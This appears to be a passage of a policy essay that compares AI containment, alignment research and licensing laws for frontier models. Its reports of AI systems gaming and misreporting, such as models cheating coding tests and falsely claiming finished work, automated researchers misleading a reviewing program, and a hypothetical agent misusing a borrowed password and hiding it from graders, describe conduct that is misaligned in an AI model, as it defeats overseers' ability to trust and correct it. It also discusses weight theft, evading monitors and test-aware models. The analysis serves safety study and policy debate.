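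Suleyman would also make systems easier to contain by building them for particular purposes. His "humanist superintelligence" is very capable AI that works on specific problems in fields such as medicine and clean energy, with real restrictions on its autonomy. His main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% for human doctors. Such a system needs patient records and a way to order tests, but it doesn't need a terminal or permission to set its own goals. The result suggests that a specialised system can be very useful, but it doesn't test his claim that such systems are easier to contain. Specialised systems may also be hard to sell outside medicine. Coding agents sell well because they can work across a customer's software, and taking away their terminals would remove most of what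 customers pay for.

### What a company can buy by a given date

A second, practical argument for containment is that a chief executive with a fixed budget and a launch date can promise security work more credibly than she can promise a theory of why agents keep their aims. A company that wants to secure its customer database can hire a security firm, agree a completion date and pay another firm to try to break in. If it hired a hundred good researchers to develop the theory, it might find a year later that they had ruled out several ideas and confirmed none.

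Gekker and colleagues show what such a programme might look like. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations which security work mattered most and which gave the best value for money. The respondents ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents, and rules for what AI agents may do in outside systems. They ranked a public collection of security tools and guidance as the best value for money. For each priority, specialists proposed projects people could start on.

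Some security work also has to start years before anyone needs it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets requirements for resisting the most capable states, and its first version concentrates on new facilities, hardware purchases and organisational skills because these take a long time to put in place. If a developer expects to have a model in 2028 that a foreign government would badly want to steal, it has to start designing the building before then. This is a good reason to start on containment first, but not to put off alignment research, which should also start early because it might take two years or twenty.

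The contrast between work that money can buy and work that it can't is also less sharp for the most capable systems. The eighth item on the list of important priorities is a tamper-resistant hardware module for guarding model weights, which engineers still have to design. The ninth is formal verification, which here means building protections that can provably prevent a system from taking certain dangerous actions, such as copying out data without permission. A company can fund both, but it can't know when either will be ready. Although the billing company can buy its sandbox today, a developer trying to contain an agent more capable than its own engineers may depend on inventions that don't exist yet.

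### Guarding the weights

The restrictions on the billing agent are mostly in the computers around the model, so they don't restrict a stolen copy. Someone who steals the weights can run the same model with no sandbox or monitoring, which means that containing a model also requires guarding its weights. RAND concluded that a thief who had the weights would need only computing power and the model's architecture, which is harder to protect than the weights. In 2024, running a frontier model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words), while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. By then, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

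RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels, each meant to withstand stronger attackers than the last.

| Level | What it should probably stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by experienced hackers | Extra login checks, records of who gained access |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
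| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled insiders | Fewer people with access, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Special facilities and hardware, planned years ahead |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 is how much the attacking state wants the weights. RAND estimated that SL4 attackers could carry out operations at that level more than 100 times a year, while even the most advanced states rarely mount the kind of operation that SL5 should resist. Probably no defense can guarantee stopping an SL5 attack, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* claims only that its measures "could plausibly thwart" one.

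Outsiders can't easily tell which level a developer meets. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, pointed out that this information isn't publicly stated anywhere. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become less common. A developer that still allowed this would miss one of RAND's measures for SL2. RAND also intended its levels as guidance, not as a mandatory standard, so a company that claimed to meet SL3 would not necessarily have passed an official test. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues concluded that companies and governments had not yet adopted systematic practices for AI security.

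Developers' secrecy about their security weakens the practical argument for containment. Security work may be easier to audit than alignment research, but customers and governments gain little from that if the results stay inside the company. Publishing the details of the defences would help attackers, but developers could let an outside auditor inspect them and publish only the security level reached.

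Even perfect protection of the weights would leave much of the containment problem unsolved. RAND studied theft and left out misuse through ordinary, authorised access. A developer at SL5 could keep every foreign spy away from the weights and still have the billing agent corrupt a month of invoices while running where it was supposed to. Gekker and colleagues try to cover more of the problem by including cases in which an AI system attacks the computers that host it. Rivals can also catch up without stealing any weights, by learning the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers these ideas, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation or pick up from a glance at a screen.

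### Will a race leave the limits in place?

A contained agent is less useful, so developers have a reason to loosen its limits. Suppose the billing agent proposes 100 changes a night and an engineer needs six minutes to check each one, which adds up to ten hours, longer than a working day. The supplier could require approval only for the ten changes that touch customers' invoices, which would take an hour. That is a sensible compromise, and the detailed permission rules that Gekker and colleagues recommend would make it easier. But if a rival then requires approval for only five changes and the supplier matches it, each step looks small while the engineer reviews fewer and fewer changes. Isolation also makes a model less useful. RAND noted that customers expect constant online access to these models, which limits how far a company can isolate them.

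Suleyman accepts much of this objection. He wrote that less safe systems might "operate more freely" as well as develop faster, and called this a collective action problem, in which companies face the same dilemma over limits as over speed. In September 2026, Microsoft published a code of conduct for its own models, with a clear chain of command and a set of constraints. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reported that Suleyman also called on developers to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties, but declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. A code that binds one company doesn't remove its rivals' reason to loosen their limits, and may help them win its customers.

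Companies will pay for some containment even without an agreement, because stolen weights hurt the developer and corrupted invoices drive away customers. But protection against a determined state mostly benefits people outside the company, and Gekker and colleagues want public money for security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. Companies in a race will therefore probably keep the ordinary protections and neglect the expensive ones, which matter most if models become very dangerous.

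Another worry is that people favour containment because it is easy to buy, whether or not it is enough. A board can count the auditors it has hired and the laptops it has locked down, but those counts don't show whether a model more capable than its engineers would stay within its limits. The people recommending these purchases may also be selling them. Three contributors to *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, which tests and audits security for AI developers, and Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshop that produced the rankings. Another contributor co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. The report disclosed all this and was independently reviewed at RAND by people with no financial stake in the outcome.

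Microsoft has an interest too. Until October 2025, its agreement with OpenAI stopped it from pursuing AGI independently, according to NDTV Profit, so a case for narrower systems suited a company that had started late on general ones. These interests don't make the advice wrong, but they are a reason for buyers to ask what each measure would stop. A sandbox and an expired password would have prevented the damage the billing agent did. For a superintelligence, Suleyman himself calls being contained, aligned and safe only the "basics", so he would not consider containment alone enough.

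A developer's containment also doesn't restrain a rival's model. Suleyman wrote that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part in the work, even before anyone dealt with bad actors and "crazy garage tinkerers". Better security can prevent a rival from stealing a dangerous model, but it doesn't help when the rival trains its own or when a developer publishes its model's weights. RAND observed that once weights are published, there is no longer any value in guarding particular copies.

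Alignment research has a similar weakness, since making one company's agent trustworthy doesn't change another's. But a published alignment method could help every developer that chose to use it, while each developer has to pay for its own guards, hardware and staff to check what its agents do. Someone who thinks the greatest danger will come from a less careful company therefore has a reason to put alignment research first, provided that company would use the results.

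## The case for putting alignment research first

People who would put alignment research first start from the fact that even a developer with perfect containment would have to release something in order to have anything to sell. They think containment gives researchers time, but that this time is wasted unless they use it to work out how to give AI systems the right aims.

### Work that nobody can check

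Once an engineer installs the billing agent's repair on the live system, the sandbox no longer protects the customers. A sandbox also can't protect people once someone uses an AI's drug design or factory plan. An AI is useful only if people act on its work, so their safety depends on how well they check that work first.

The company could hire more people if it lacked the time to check 100 changes a night, but hiring wouldn't solve the problem a much more capable agent would cause. Suppose the agent rewrites the whole billing system in a way that none of the company's engineers can follow, and the new system passes every test they can think of. The company can reject it and lose most of the agent's value, or install it and hope that it contains no subtle mistake and no hidden way back into the customer database.

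In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) try to identify which tasks are hard to check. Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear standard of success. Others, such as saying whether a photo contains a bus, have no clear standard, but people still judge them well. The dangerous tasks have no clear standard, and people's judgement of them is systematically flawed. Models already make errors on difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that this could change as developers give agents work that is harder to verify.

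A much more capable AI may get past its containment. An AI with the right aims would need neither containment nor checks. But nobody can promise to discover by a given date how to build one, so developers have to start alignment research long before containment fails.

That last step is a reason to start alignment research early, but not to put off containment. The argument also assumes that checking gets harder as the work gets better, which isn't always true. A computer can check a long formal proof that no person could have written. The more of the valuable work that can be checked this way, the longer containment and checking will be enough.

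### When models grade their successors

AI models can also help with the checking, and the leading developers plan to rely on this. Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute before he co-founded Resolution. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the companies' plans as a mix of training models to have good character, using models to supervise other models, and watching closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work but worries about a "phase shift" when models become more capable than the people who supervise them.

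Today a person can usually tell whether the billing agent did a good job, and can correct the reward if training encouraged the wrong thing. Once models surpass human level, they will increasingly determine the feedback that trains the next models. Suppose the model that grades the billing agent's successor has a slight fault: it gives full marks to any repair whose borrowed password doesn't appear in the records. The successor learns to keep its use of borrowed passwords out of the records. If it then grades the next model, it passes the fault on, and by then no person can follow the work well enough to notice.

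All the companies' evidence comes from before this shift, so they have to assume that good behaviour will carry over. Irving distrusts that assumption partly because of his work at DeepMind around 2022, where his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things. It did fairly well, but when they then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. He and Amodei had already disagreed about this in 2018 or 2019, when both were at OpenAI. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to still behave well when scaled up.

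One story about a 2022 chatbot is weak evidence about the models of 2026, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better. His case rests more on the consequences of guessing wrong. When a capability experiment produces a weak model, its developers notice and try again, but a serious enough alignment failure might leave nobody able to try again.

Irving expects superintelligence within two or three years, though he accepts that it could take ten or twenty. He therefore doesn't see research as a substitute for slowing down, and wants governments to slow development now while researchers pursue a much wider range of ideas. Amodei also argues that gaining a year or two would help alignment.

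### What a theory would add

Empirical alignment research trains and tests existing models. An empirical team could invent thousands of situations with stray passwords, reward the billing agent for leaving them alone, and measure how often it did so in situations it hadn't seen. Theorists want to know why the training worked and when it would stop working. A good theory might show that one training method preserves this behaviour in a far more capable successor, provided some measurable condition holds, or that another method is bound to fail. The developer could then choose a method before training the successor, whereas it can only test the successor afterwards.

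Resolution aims to provide this early confidence. According to its launch statement, the empirical programmes at AI companies are unlikely to do so before someone trains a superintelligence. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch in June 2026 and quoted the founders as saying that "alignment is not on track". The founders came from the alignment team at the AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a start-up that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. When it was still called Sequent, the organisation planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

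Resolution will spread its effort over several lines of work, any of which could fail. Learning theory studies what a system picks up from training and how that carries over to new situations. Scalable oversight research looks for ways for weaker supervisors to judge stronger systems. In one version, two models debate an answer until they narrow their disagreement to a single point that a person can judge. The other areas are complexity theory, the personas that models adopt, philosophy, and agent foundations, which examines basic concepts such as what it means for one agent to trust another.

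Irving doesn't expect a complete proof of safety. He would be glad to show that one family of methods works and another runs into a fundamental obstacle, because companies would then know which to scale up and which to abandon. But a theorem applies to a real model only if the model meets its assumptions, and people may misjudge whether it does.

Funding for alignment research is small by the industry's standards. Resolution has a $108 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power it needs. At full capacity, Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI alone will cost about that much every day and a half. OpenAI has given about £5.6 million to The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for outside research, in case today's dominant methods don't scale. A few hundred million dollars more would transform the field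 without noticeably delaying any company's next model. This is a good practical argument for funding it now, though it is less certain that enough people could spend the money well.

### Too late for theory?

For most of the field's history, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, was the best-known institution working on alignment theory. Its researchers did much of the early work on agent foundations. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the institute would put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments needed to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

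MIRI has since become more outspoken. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and called for an international halt. MIRI agrees that containment can't substitute for alignment and that alignment may take a very long time. If alignment takes twenty years and superintelligence takes three, putting alignment research first doesn't help, because only more time would.

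In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a member of the team wrote that its work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. The researcher generally ranks delaying or stopping the AI race above technical research. The team hopes AI will speed up its work, but the researcher is unsure how much it will help.

### Research by machine

If AI could do years of alignment research in months, the research might be done in time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a modest version of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study carried out partly at Anthropic. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten alignment failures that public tests can already measure.

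| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with a user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised to get past its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it has the information to know is false |
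| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small open-weight model, and wrote a short paper about the method before seeing any result. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The researcher then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored it, and all five researchers could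 see the result before their next attempt.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that rose from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of three to five such tests (for three, the cube root of their product). Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero, so a method had to improve the model on every test to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

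On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. In almost every case, they reduced the bad behaviour in longer conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool.

For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour, and the humans $150.

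That result is less decisive than it sounds, because the humans got one attempt and never saw a score, while the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have done well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities. A second attempt might have fixed that. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at the leading companies might have done better. They also found that starting an automated researcher from a human idea didn't improve its results. But every run began with a survey of human research, and the proposals mostly followed it. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used the same basic technique.

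In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

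A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most were reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in eight the researcher tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of these became a reported method. Chen and colleagues point out that their researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that one more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring.

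Judging by the study, known, measurable failures will probably become easy to reduce. No such test exists for the phase shift that Irving fears, and Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, expect automated research to go wrong where such tests are missing. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps researchers decide whether the next is safe. Researchers could be badly overconfident in that decision even if no model is trying to sabotage the work. Training rewards research that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people miss.

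Researchers also have to combine the separate findings into one judgement. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 30%. Papers by copies of one model are likely to share assumptions that nobody has noticed. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here they might come to light only after a misaligned superintelligence has been released.

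Resolution nevertheless plans to automate much of its research. Its founders argue that theory makes this safer, because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when people must decide which lines of automated research to trust. Their argument is plausible for mathematics, where a computer can check each step, but less so for Resolution's work on philosophy or personas.

### Catching failures instead of predicting them

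Samuel Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, took a position between theory and containment in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). He doubted that anyone would soon be able to predict whether a particular attempt at alignment would work, so he argued that developers should concentrate on noticing when an attempt fails and trying again.

The developer of the billing agent would train it with present methods and then examine it in many ways. Some staff would look inside the model for signs of deception, others would set traps by leaving passwords where it could find them, and monitors would keep watching it after release. If something looked wrong, the developer would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change the procedure and repeat the checks. Bowman hypothesized that the warning signs would probably disappear after a fairly small number of rounds, and that the resulting model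 would very likely be aligned.

Bowman's plan shares tools with containment, but he would use warning signs to measure the model's alignment and improve it. He limited the plan to systems at about the level of human experts. He expected that far beyond that level, present training methods would become less reliable and models would get past the checks in ways no human tester would think of. He hoped that by then well-aligned models could do much of the safety research, which again raises the problem of judging their work.

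Repeated testing can also select a model that passes the tests without being safe. If every retrained version of the agent is still misaligned, and the checks miss each one with a probability of 5%, the chance that one gets through in ten rounds is about 40%. Bowman thought a developer with excellent and varied checks might run thousands of rounds without much loss, while one with only two or three checks could be in trouble after a handful.

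Bowman's main evidence was that thorough testing might have caught almost every case of misalignment seen up to then. That evidence is now harder to rely on because models often recognise tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the case of Claude Opus 4.6, which remarked so often on being tested that the evaluation group Apollo Research concluded its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of alignment. Going back to an earlier stage of training also takes time. Bowman accepted that if the process proved slow and expensive, his plan would work only if competition and regulation allowed developers enough time.

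### How researchers rank the work

The Singapore Consensus comes closest to a collective view. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they exist, and making society more resilient to failures. It also names three priorities as critical after the past year's developments: preventing and withstanding misuse, making open-weight models safer, and finding evaluations and methods of "both alignment and control" that still work when a model resists oversight.

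The contributors list alignment and control under the same priority, without ranking one above the other. This is only weak evidence that they consider the two equally important, since the organisers set out to record points of agreement and, according to the conclusion, not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the work. The document also excludes policy research, so it can't settle whether any of the research it covers should come before a slowdown or a licensing law.

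It cautions that methods for mathematically guaranteeing a system's behaviour are not yet practical for frontier models. It also warns that a developer working on scalable oversight can use what it learns about supervising more capable systems to build them, perhaps beyond the point where people can monitor them.

The contributors also doubt that a shortage of science is the main obstacle. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them. Companies lacked a strong enough reason to use what was already known, and further alignment research wouldn't have given them one.

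## The case for licensing and binding rules

A law could give companies the incentive they have lacked to use safety measures they already know about. People who put licensing first often want more containment and more alignment research too, but they doubt that a developer will do either properly while its rivals can skip the work and launch sooner. They would bind every competitor first and debate which safety work is best afterwards. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that AI companies should have to accept public conditions before opening for business, as banks, pharmaceutical firms and nuclear plants already do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

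The two-team race in Armstrong and colleagues' model helps explain the appeal of a common rule. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader could go no higher than a safety level of 0.4, which left a 60% chance of disaster. If a law forbids either team to release an AI with a safety level below 0.7, a follower that obeys it can go no lower than that. The leader, still 0.2 ahead, can then raise its own safety to just under 0.9 and win. The chance of disaster falls to about 10%, below the 30% that the law would allow.

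Cheating would be tempting, though. With the leader at 0.9, the follower could win by secretly going slightly below 0.7. That is worth nearly 0.7 to it, while holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. To deter cheating, the expected penalty must therefore be at least a quarter of the value of a safe win. The calculation assumes that a regulator can measure safety, which is the hardest part of any real licence.

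### From permission to penalty

A licensing law first has to define who needs permission. Legislators mostly go by the amount of computation used in training, because they can set a figure before anyone knows what a model can do. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations, plus a financial test of more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research and development spending. Most universities and start-ups would be exempt. But computation is a poor measure of danger, since the amount needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

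The developer then has to show that the model meets a standard. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, the standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with more risk than a trivial one. Under Anthropic's framework, the standard is whether a significant risk of catastrophe remains with safeguards in place, whatever the benefits. The shortage of tests for alignment is a problem for both standards.

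Someone other than the developer should check the evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggested using either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. Private evaluators could start sooner, but a developer might choose the most lenient one. Anthropic's framework suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high.

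An official, a judge or a legislature could hold the power to refuse, with some route of appeal. After a breach, the authorities could fine the company, suspend the model, withdraw the licence or prosecute. Most violations of the FRONTIER Act would carry fines of up to $1 million a day each, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so one such fine would be roughly half a percent of its daily revenue. The fine for defying an order to suspend a model would be up to $10 million a day, or less than 6%. Wilful defiance would also be a crime, which probably matters more to an executive than the money. Anthropic's framework would scale fines with worldwide revenue.

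### What a licence adds

Disclosure requirements make a developer publish what it found, but they don't stop it from releasing the model. An audit checks whether a company followed its safety plan, so a company with a bad plan can still pass.

Liability applies after harm has happened. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the operators and developers of agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The threat of a lawsuit might well persuade the billing agent's supplier to protect its customers' invoices, but it works less well against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

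A power to block is the closest alternative to a licence, but it lets the model go on sale unless an official acts in time. If the agency is short of staff, a licence requirement delays the developer, whereas a power to block leaves the public to bear any harm from a model released before the agency decides. Much of the argument over who should regulate AI is therefore about what happens while a decision is pending.

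Amodei compares his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft design before airlines carry passengers in it. His company's framework is looser. Developers would have to test their models, publish the results and bring in an outside evaluator, but they wouldn't need permission for each release. The FRONTIER Act doesn't license models either. It requires licences only for the private verifiers who assess the biggest developers.

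### Laws already in force or on the way

The EU has gone furthest among the jurisdictions with laws on frontier models. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The developer needs no permit, but the European Commission can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On the $53 billion in revenue that forecasters expected Anthropic to make in 2026, the maximum would be about $1.6 billion. The law scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers over these models to begin in August 2026.

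California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Shortly before the bill became law in 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that it would require large developers to publish safety policies and risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments confidentially and protect whistleblowers. Violations could lead to fines. To comply, Anthropic published a framework that covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and explains how the company protects its model weights.

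New York passed the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei groups both with SB 53 as transparency laws. He supported such laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and strict rules might have produced a lot of paperwork while missing the worst risks. By June 2026, the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had convinced him that it was time for binding rules.

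The federal government can also halt a model without any AI law. On 12 June 2026, American export controls stopped Anthropic from offering two of its models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Rejecting a licensing law therefore wouldn't necessarily leave developers alone. An official might instead use a power that legislators wrote for something else, with no published test for the company to pass.

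### Five proposals for Washington

Anthropic began showing lawmakers a draft bill in the autumn of 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

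Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a duty of care, a legal obligation to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a disagreement over who should run the safety tests.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter framework is the most comprehensive licensing proposal. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. Both would have to renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release.

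*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combines licensing with a prohibition. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has working rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

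| Proposal | Who has to comply | Before release | Who could stop a model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | In its June framework: developers above 10^25 operations with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Tests, a safety plan and a public report; outside evaluators review the developer periodically | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
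| Senate duty-of-care draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Design aimed at preventing catastrophe; testing still in dispute | The government, subject to challenge in court | No text published by mid-September; Republicans lose the Senate in January |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for the biggest | A public report; the biggest also need continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | The Secretary of Commerce, for 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time | Introduced; Trahan is rewriting it |
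| National AI Charter | "AI companies", a term the framework leaves undefined | A charter, plus government tests and approval for high-risk systems | The federal government, by withholding approval or ordering a shutdown | Framework, not yet a bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers of advanced models; for superintelligence, everyone | No advanced development during the pause, then authorisation and approval | A new federal department | In committee |

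The November midterm elections made federal AI rules more likely but didn't guarantee them. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI as "negative forces", can still veto a bill. Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him. Bills lapse if Congress hasn't passed them by the end of its term in early January, so Trahan, Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs.

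Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. By 1 December, Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors, the part of the race that is hardest for outsiders to observe.

Trahan would also change how the bill treats state law, one of the main points of conflict between the parties. The July version forbids states to impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside verification or incident reporting, a clause its sponsors aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Anthropic's draft would also override some state rules, while Jayapal would let states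 be stricter. If Congress overrode the state laws and then gave the federal regulator little money, developers could end up with fewer duties than they have now.

### One dangerous release, seven sets of rules

A hypothetical developer has taken in $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI over three years. It trained its newest agent with 2 × 10^26 operations. In tests, the agent broke into a copy of a regional electricity company's network in three of ten attempts, without human help. The developer has added a filter that blocks requests for attacks, but its own testers got around it within a week. It wants to start selling the agent on 1 March.

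California's SB 53 would require the developer to publish its assessment of the risk, but would not let the state block the agent's release. The European Commission could seek to restrict or recall the agent, probably after its launch. The White House might use export controls again.

If the FRONTIER Act were in force, the company would be in the top tier, and a verifier would continually assess how well it controls catastrophic risks. The verifier couldn't stop the launch. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. An order would normally also cover a slightly retrained version of the agent or a new agent trained largely on its outputs.

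The Secretary's power to act depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. If a judge takes this to mean that the *risk* exists now, three break-ins out of ten may be enough. If it means that the *catastrophe* is about to happen, the Secretary might have to wait for signs that someone plans to use the agent against a real power company.

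Anthropic's draft also requires an imminent risk, and an evaluator that finds one has 72 hours to report it. But the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a judge, and the agent could be on sale in the meantime. Under the Senate negotiators' bill, the government could block the release, and the developer would have to sue to reverse the decision. Their bill might not cover this agent, since Cruz described the talks as concerning biological or nuclear threats.

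Under Jayapal's charter, the agent would stay in an isolated government testing facility until it passed its tests. The filter's failure would probably keep it there. If the agent passed and then attacked somebody, federal inspectors could order the company to shut it down.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company could not lawfully have developed such an advanced agent during the pause. Afterwards it would need authorisation to develop the agent and approval to deploy it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The new department would supervise the removal of abilities such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. That would protect the electricity company, but it might also take away a tool its engineers could have used to find weaknesses in their own systems. Crowell & Moring list the capacity to enter secured systems without authorisation and the ability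 to accelerate AI research among the bill's criteria for superintelligence. Read broadly, those criteria might fit models already on sale.

A rule that applies only at release can come too late. In July 2026, agents reached Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation, before anyone had a release to approve. The FRONTIER Act partly covers such cases, because the Secretary could suspend development and internal use as well as deployment. The Sanders–Casar bill covers development from the start.

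### Who writes the rules

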